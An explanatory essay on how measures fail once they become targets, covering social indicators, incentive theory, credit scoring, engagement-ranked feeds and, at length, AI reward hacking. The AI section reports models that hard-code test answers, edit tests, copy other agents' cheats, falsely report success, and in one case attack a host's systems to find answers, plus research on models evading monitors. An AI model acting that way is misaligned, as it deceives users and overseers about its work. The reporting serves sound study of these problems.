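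The American military introduced the body count in Vietnam as a more honest measure of enemy casualties. Earlier estimates had been impossible to verify and unbelievably high, so the new figure included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began judging individual units by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell blames this pressure for the massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians. He offers no evidence about the soldiers' motives, so his explanation of the massacre is much less well supported than his account of how the use of the measure changed.

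### Paying contractors for test scores

In the 1969–70 school year, the school system in Texarkana, Arkansas, hired a private firm to teach pupils who were likely to drop out. The firm's pay depended on how far it raised their achievement above a guaranteed minimum of one grade level. Early reports were very good, but an outside evaluator then discovered that the firm had been teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. The firm replied that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that test. Campbell reports that most people found this scandalous, but the firm was right about the contract, which paid for higher test scores and did not include the schools' real goal.

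Encouraged by the early reports, the federal Office of Economic Opportunity tried similar contracts with six firms in 18 school districts, at a cost of about $6 million. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the results in *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*. Based on their pupils' progress between the first and last tests, the firms had earned on average only 33 per cent of the maximum possible payment. The Office then added about $845,000 to the proposed payments for lost teaching time, and about $172,000 by reimbursing costs for some classes instead of paying by results. According to GAO, the final payments to the three firms that had settled had little or no relationship to what their pupils achieved.

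The adjustments had a basis, because some of the firms had worked under difficult conditions. But a payer that makes up the shortfall after poor results is no longer paying for results. The experiment also did not settle whether such contracts work. The Office concluded that the firms had done no better than ordinary schools, but GAO considered the comparison unreliable because most of the groups differed in prior achievement, race or family income, and some had much more class time than others.

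### Two tasks, only one of them measured

Even a teacher who would never leak an answer may shift effort towards the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this makes performance pay a bad idea. In their example, a teacher divides time between basic skills, which tests measure, and curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't.

Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are divided. The value to pupils is √(b × c), where b is the hours spent on basic skills and c the hours spent on curiosity. The school can ask for 20 hours of each, which gives a value of 20. Now the school adds a bonus for test results. An hour of either kind takes the same effort, but only time on basic skills raises the bonus, so the teacher moves all 40 hours there. The value to pupils falls to zero, even if the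 teacher works ten extra hours to earn more. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in this situation has no bonus.

This result is extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same hours and pupils get nothing of value if either is missing. In a milder case, each extra unit of measured work displaces k units of unmeasured work. If one ignores the risk that a bonus adds to the teacher's income, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

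bonus = value of measured work − k × value of unmeasured work

with both values per unit of work. If both kinds are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, only half of what the measured work is worth. If the unmeasured work is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the school would do best to discourage measured work. In practice it would pay no bonus, since a teacher can always lower test scores at no cost. The two tasks can also help each other, for example if teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to think. Then k is negative, and the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify.

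A more accurate test of basic skills would not solve the problem, because it would still omit the rest of a teacher's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the job instead, so that one teacher covers basic skills and can earn a bonus, while another teaches the rest for a fixed wage.

Their evidence comes from patterns in business contracts. For example, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no performance pay. The theory explains this difference well. Franchisees also profit from the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, so a strong incentive to sell is less likely to make them neglect it. But franchisees and managers also differ in other ways, so the pattern alone cannot rule out other explanations.

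### People who adapt to a predictive model

Lenders that use statistical models to predict who will repay face the same problem with loan applicants. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse a model that statisticians build from past records nobody had manipulated and then make public. (Goodhart's law is named after the second author.) New applicants can alter their own data, and they do so as long as the higher score is worth the trouble.

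Suppose a lender's score gives β points for each phone call an applicant makes in a week, because people who phoned more used to repay more reliably. Making *a* extra calls takes effort worth (*c*/2)*a*² points to the applicant. The net gain, β*a* − (*c*/2)*a*², is largest when *a* = β/*c*. The score then rises by β²/*c*, and the effort is worth β²/(2*c*) points. With β = 2 and *c* = 0.5, every applicant makes four extra calls and gains 8 points for effort worth 4.

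The lender can correct for this by subtracting 8 from every score. The predictions are then as accurate as they would be with honest data, so a lender that checked only its model's accuracy would see no problem. But the applicants still have to make the calls, because anyone who stopped would save 4 and lose 8. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, in which people keep manipulating their data although they gain nothing from it.

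The inflation depends on the square of β, so the lender can reduce it by spreading the weight across several inputs. If the inputs are equally hard to change, one input with a coefficient of 2 inflates the score by 8 points, while four with coefficients of 0.5 inflate it by 2 points in total. Statisticians often penalise large coefficients already, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in old data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that statisticians would choose a heavier penalty if they also counted the effort applicants waste.

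Subtracting a constant works only if everyone inflates the score by the same amount. If the difficulty of inflating a figure depends on the percentage change, as it might with company accounts, people with larger true figures add more, and the lender has to reduce the coefficient instead. The problem is harder when some applicants can easily make extra calls and others cannot make any. The score then partly measures how easily each applicant can manipulate it, and the lender cannot tell which applicants find it easy.

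In such cases, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) recommends making decisions depend less on the data. Suppose the lender halves the coefficient from 2 to 1. The misleading part of the score then shrinks more than the useful part, because applicants who can easily make calls gain 2 points instead of 8, while a real difference between two applicants still counts for half as much as before.

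In a study of 1,557 people in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues tested the idea of planning for manipulation. They built a phone app resembling those that lenders use to set credit limits, and paid people to change particular habits to learn how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in their length. The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings for phone use that the app rated as similar to a high earner's, for example.

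When participants learned how the rule worked, standard models' predictions became 23 per cent less accurate on average. The predictions of a model that allowed for how hard each habit was to change became only about 8 per cent less accurate. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers varied how much people knew. Accuracy could fall further with real loans, where the stakes are higher and borrowers have years to learn from one another.

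### When people meet the target without gaming it

Some targets lead to real improvement. A recent case comes from a medium-sized software company, whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it adds the change to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the 802 developers studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month by April 2026.

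Developers could have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues looked for signs of gaming. Output barely changed when the company announced the target but rose for individual developers once they began using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

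These checks make deliberate splitting unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. AI can write long code as easily as short code, so size no longer indicates effort, and some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults in the new code. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the added code.

Code review, which the target did not include, suffered. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews took over much of the work. This looks like Holmstrom and Milgrom's neglected task, except that the typical reviewer still wrote about as many commented reviews each month as before, while silent approvals doubled. Careful review mostly failed to keep up with the number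 of pull requests, rather than shrinking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that figure would not reveal slower damage.

Counting pull requests can also overstate what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by 30 per cent. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor summarising research on the same question, reports that many more new apps appeared while total downloads stayed flat. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a minimal audience rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. A company that rewarded pull requests could get many more of them without much more software that people want, though none of these findings is evidence of gaming.

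Researchers have disagreed about waiting-time targets in English hospitals. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported gaming, while Steven Kelman and John Friedman found real improvement in emergency departments without gaming. Both pairs may be right, since some managers can game a target while most shorten the waits. If Kelman and Friedman are right, a measure can remain good after it becomes a target.

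Campbell wrote only that heavy use exposes an indicator to pressure and makes distortion more likely, so this objection does not refute his wording. People under pressure may still improve the work if that is easier than gaming the number. A hospital with a badly organised emergency department can shorten waits easily by reorganising it, while one that is already well run and full has fewer honest ways to do so. This makes the law more plausible but harder to test, because it fits both improvement and gaming unless someone predicts in advance which will be easier.

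Goodhart evidently did not think that every target fails. He advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which introduced modern inflation targeting. The commentary *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues from this that the popular version of his law cannot be right. But inflation is an easier case than the money supply, because it is much closer to what a central bank wants to control and the bank does not compile the price index itself. Campbell likewise listed the American cost-of-living index among the few indicators that seemed fairly resistant to corruption, and wanted researchers to find out why.

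### Safeguards and their limits

The most obvious safeguard is to have someone else check the numbers. An outside evaluator exposed the problem in Texarkana, and the Seattle teachers' union acted as a watchdog in a later experiment with teaching contracts. Campbell wanted institutions to build in such checks permanently. They work best against false records and leaked answers, but an auditor who confirmed the weight of every Soviet nail would not have made the factory produce the sizes people needed.

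Using several indicators might help, because a factory that had to meet targets for both weight and number could not concentrate entirely on the largest nails or the smallest. Campbell, like many others, assumed that several imperfect measures would be safer than one, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted it.

*Building less-flawed metrics* gives reasons for and against adding more indicators. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, then science, art and sport don't affect it, and even a crude measure of them gives the school a reason not to drop them. But more tests take up more teaching time, and they don't protect against cheating if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way. Additional indicators are therefore most useful when they cover neglected parts of the goal and when gaming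 one makes it harder to do well on another.

An organisation can also make a metric harder to game by keeping it secret, varying the weights at random or choosing them after the work is done. Some AI leaderboards use secret test questions for this reason. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns that people gradually work out a secret metric from who gets rewarded, and that weights chosen randomly or afterwards can seem unfair. Human judgement can account for things that no formula includes, but it encourages people to flatter the judges. Secrecy may be less necessary than it seems, since publishing the rule in Kenya reduced accuracy only slightly when the model had allowed for manipulation.

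People are under less pressure when they have to meet a minimum standard instead of maximising a figure, because they gain nothing by exceeding the standard. But limits can also become targets. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews could work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

Lowering the stakes may do more than any of these checks. Campbell trusted Chicago's census, on which little depended, more than its vote count, although the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. This suggests that the safeguards could not make up for the difference in stakes. One city is weak evidence, however, and the comparison does not show that the safeguards were useless, since they existed partly because people had strong reasons to cheat.

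In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell proposed that researchers should evaluate policies and never the administrators who run them, because administrators who feared for their jobs would sabotage the measurements. He also proposed that politicians should promise to keep working on a problem instead of promising that a particular programme will succeed, so that they could risk finding out that it had failed. Critics objected that a leader who sounds so tentative will not inspire anyone to carry out the reform properly, and Campbell conceded that he had no solution.

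Low stakes are also hard to preserve, because people find new uses for a number they trust. Campbell expected opinion surveys to come under the same pressure as votes once they began to influence local services. Schools in England introduced a short phonics check to find six-year-olds at risk of falling behind in reading. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, the check soon became a way to grade teachers and schools, and it added almost nothing to what existing assessments showed about the children.

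## How AI models pass a test without doing the task

An AI agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the agent couldn't have known that it was cheating, because it didn't know what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

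Today's language models can usually infer what people want, but they still hack rewards, most visibly when they write software. Developers use automated tests to train and evaluate coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A test runs the agent's program on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the expected answers. The user wants a program that works on every input, including untested ones. A correct program passes the tests, but so does one that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. An agent can sometimes edit the tests as well. If reward depends only on passing, training reinforces these behaviours as strongly as writing a correct program.

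### How often models cheat

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for reward hacking in an early version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, in roughly 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench made cheating easier because o3 could read the whole scoring program, but the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

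After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results for one task, which METR ran 20 times with each set of instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added, and in 95 per cent when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs each, the increase to 95 per cent could easily be chance.

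People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This comparison slightly understates how much people cheated, because they had simpler ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

An ordinary test score doesn't show whether a model did the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating by using tests that contradict the task description. For example, a model might be asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, but be tested on whether the function says 7 is not prime. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so any program that passed must have violated the instructions. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76 per cent of tasks drawn from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong. The rate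 was 54 per cent when the tests included both the correct test and one that contradicted it, perhaps because the conflict was easier to notice. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time.

These figures say little about how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. They are better evidence of what models do when honest work fails, and of how much the set-up matters:

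| Change to the set-up | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short puzzles | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | Real software projects | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The strict instructions worked much better than METR's request not to cheat. One likely reason is that they told the model to stop and explain the faulty test instead, but the tasks also differed. On real software projects, similar instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. The option to stop helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

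Zhong and colleagues also varied how many times a model could submit its work. Allowing several attempts, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average honest pass rate from 80 to 83 per cent and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

### Newer models

Rogero's survey describes several cases from 2026. In February and March, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. In July, OpenAI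 models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to the tests they had been assigned.

These cases are striking, and Rogero wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Serious cheating is much rarer in everyday use. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for false reports of success and attempts to weaken review, and classed nearly 2 per cent as flagrant or highly consequential.

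It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found that they generally do, but their exception was Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. There is clearer evidence that the methods of cheating have become more elaborate.

Cheating also makes the tests less useful to the people who run them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. METR could no longer rely on the test for prediction, just as the Bank of England could no longer rely on its money equation.

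### What training teaches besides the trick

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025). According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack made models much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed such behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

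A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so the training doesn't reward it for breaking them. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later studies have found cases where it fails.

Penalising an agent for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. A developer could have a second model read the agent's work and deduct reward whenever it detects a cheat, but the second model's verdict is itself a proxy. METR warns that training against it also rewards cheats the second model cannot detect, and reports that OpenAI found this happening in some experiments. METR considers it safer to use the second model to find flaws in the scoring, which the developer can then fix.

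A model may learn to work out what its grader (whatever scores its answers) rewards, and do that instead of what people want. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like an honest one as long as the grader rewards the right things. To test for this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

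A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Later versions also followed the grader more in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues found that an open model trained to cheat shifted towards what the grader rewards by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

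The early and late versions of o3 were intermediate, so these rates don't describe the model OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was a first attempt to repeat the finding in another model. It applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single family of models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model favour its grader.

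Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simpler model, proposes a similar hypothesis.

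Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task and the general habit of working out what the grader checks can both earn reward on all 10,000. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn reward on only 100 of them, while the general habit can still earn it on all 10,000. But honestly trying to do what the user wants is also a general habit, so variety favours both habits over narrow tricks. Following the grader has an advantage over honest effort only on tasks where the grader is wrong.

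### How cheating passes between agents

Cheating can also spread among models after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work.

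Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that their work would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

From the second round, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

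Agents copied the same code more often when it was labelled "accepted", perhaps because they treated acceptance as permission. Many copied it even after it was rejected, perhaps because the record still showed them a method that works. Both factors probably contribute. If so, catching a cheat isn't enough to stop other agents copying it while they can still read it.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. It stayed at 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams with warnings, 82 per cent of agents still cheated when the record labelled a cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

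This resembles the damage to the process that Campbell described, since one wrong result from an automated check changed how other agents did their work. It is less clear how long the damage lasts. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. But the rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The habit seems to depend mostly on what the agent can still see.

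Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. In another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's results don't show how often such outbreaks begin in ordinary use, because every task contained a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

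### Developers who optimise a public score

AI companies are under similar pressure, because customers and investors compare their models by public scores. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known rankings, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there before a release and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

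A company can raise its score just by testing several versions of a model and reporting the best result. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above the versions' true level. A company that tested only one version would not get this advantage.

The site's operators disputed the paper's account, replying that any developer could test models before release and that the leaderboard showed scores only for publicly released models. This answers part of the objection. If a published score counts only votes cast after the company has chosen its version, lucky results during testing can't inflate it. But the company has still picked the version that Arena's visitors like best, and their taste is a proxy for how useful a model is.

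Companies can also train on Arena data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. In its experiments, even limited extra Arena data produced a relative improvement of up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of test questions that resemble those on the site. A company with more of the data can therefore climb the ranking without improving equally elsewhere. The gain doesn't prove that the models got worse at anything, and training on similar questions can be legitimate if they resemble what users ask.

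### A test that survives the pressure

In mathematics, optimising against an automatic check has produced real theorems. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. According to *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof that a computer verified.

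Proof checking is hard to game because passing the check is almost the same as being right. A software test covers a few inputs, whereas a theorem can cover all of them. A program can pass three tests of a prime-number function by giving three correct answers, but a proof that the function is correct for every whole number must cover infinitely many cases, so a model can't succeed by recognising the tested ones. Making more attempts or writing stranger proofs doesn't help either, because a sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof. A reward model, by contrast, may give its highest score to an answer by mistake, and a longer search makes that more likely.

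The remaining technical risks are small. The kernel could contain a bug, or a proof could rely on an unproved assumption. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and people can run the proof through an independently written checker. They should also keep their own copy of the statement so that the model cannot change what it has to prove.

A larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that mathematicians don't have to treat division by zero as a special case. The equation 1/*x* = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics, therefore has the solution *x* = 0 in Lean. A model asked to find a solution can then give a valid proof that one exists. The problem is worse if the statement's assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from them.

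For a famous problem, many mathematicians will read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Mistranslation is a greater danger when AI models translate problems in bulk and nobody reads the translations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translated problems contain an error that makes them trivial, and a model can solve those 50 and 1 per cent of the other 950. It will prove about 60 statements, 50 of them mistranslated. The faulty translations are only 5 per cent of the total but more than 80 per cent of the successes, because the model is most likely to prove the easiest statements.

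Proofs about software have the same weakness. A developer might ask for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is easy. To rule this out, the developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

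## How feeds ranked by engagement diverge from what users value

Social media companies cannot automatically verify that a post was worth someone's time, so most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by engagement, which is recorded use such as clicks, comments, time spent or return visits. Engagement is a sensible proxy for what users value because people often engage with things they like. The two diverge when people react strongly to something they would rather not have seen, or keep scrolling after they have had enough.

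### From predictions to a feed

A platform has far more posts to choose from than anyone could read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that it typically removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates from the rest and then ranks them. To score each candidate, the platform predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It shows the highest-scoring posts first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

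Suppose a platform predicts only likes and comments. With invented probabilities for two posts, the scores are:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score at equal weights | Score with comments weighted 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.65 |

At equal weights post A ranks first, but post B overtakes it once a comment counts for more than five likes. The predictions can be accurate in both cases, because the order depends on how much weight the platform gives a comment. Post B would get the same score whether it was a friend's good news or an insult that people want to answer.

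Platforms want to find the ranking weights that keep people coming back over the long term (retention). Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that there is no agreed method for this. Their paper summarises a workshop of 18 people and draws mostly on public or leaked documents from the platforms. Testing the weights properly would take many large, long experiments, and unrecorded differences between users distort estimates from past records. A feed therefore depends on a chain of proxies, in which predicted comments stand in for real ones, comments for return visits, and return visits for value to the user.

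### When a longer visit is worth less

Engagement can mislead even a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has impulsive preferences and considered ones. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. Its interest in the visit survives each item with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits at all, the averages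 are

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the scrolling after the user has had enough, which lengthens the visit and reduces its benefit.

For example, let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows how the results change as the platform chooses content with a stronger impulsive pull. In the last column, the content also becomes more valuable, with v rising by 0.4 × p.

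| Impulsive pull (p) | Items per visit | Benefit if only the pull rises | Benefit if value rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.9, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user worse off, so the user stays away. A platform that tracked only visit length would see steady progress until users suddenly quit.

If only the pull (p) rises, visits are longest at p = 0.83, where they last 15 items and the user's benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the benefit is zero at this maximum whatever the starting values. But a platform could also reach 15 items by holding the user's considered interest (q) for longer, with q at 0.933 and p at zero, which would give a benefit of 7.5. Records of session length would not distinguish the two cases.

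If value rises with the pull, the user's benefit first grows and then falls as content becomes harder to put down, like the true reward in Karwowski's experiments. The longest visits, at p of about 0.896, again bring no benefit.

This model is theoretical and doesn't measure any real platform. It assumes that users know how their visits turn out on average, but someone who misjudges this could keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off. The model suggests that return visits are better evidence of value than long visits, because the user's considered side decides whether to open the app. This holds only if nothing else is drawing people back.

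### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users to rate individual tweets, to find out whether the site's engagement ranking showed them what they wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

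The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological list, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Reading the tweets it selected left people with a lower opinion of those opponents. Whom people followed can't alone explain the difference, because it shaped both the ranked list and the list it was compared with.

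Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. The ranking failed on politics, where it selected tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so a team that looked only at time spent would have missed this failure.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, by keeping each person's ten favourite tweets from the combined lists. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about as common. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect proxy. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without crowding out tweets from the other side. The simulation had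 only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, but a platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from opponents.

A later study suggests why the ranking might go wrong. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. Users' own values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was mainly among Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero, and it was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

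Epstein and colleagues found that people tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may be shown more posts of the same kind. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by experiment, and replies were a small share of the 961 actions it recorded from 149 people.

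### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried giving comments much more weight than likes. Metz, who reported on internal documents for CNN Business, wrote that users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017 than before. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for product teams, "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

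To pursue this goal, Facebook needed a number. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the internal point system:

- A like earned 1 point.
- An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5 points.
- A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30 points.

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The scheme did not distinguish between kind and furious comments.

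The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But public posts caused problems. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post, a list mocking white people, drew 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

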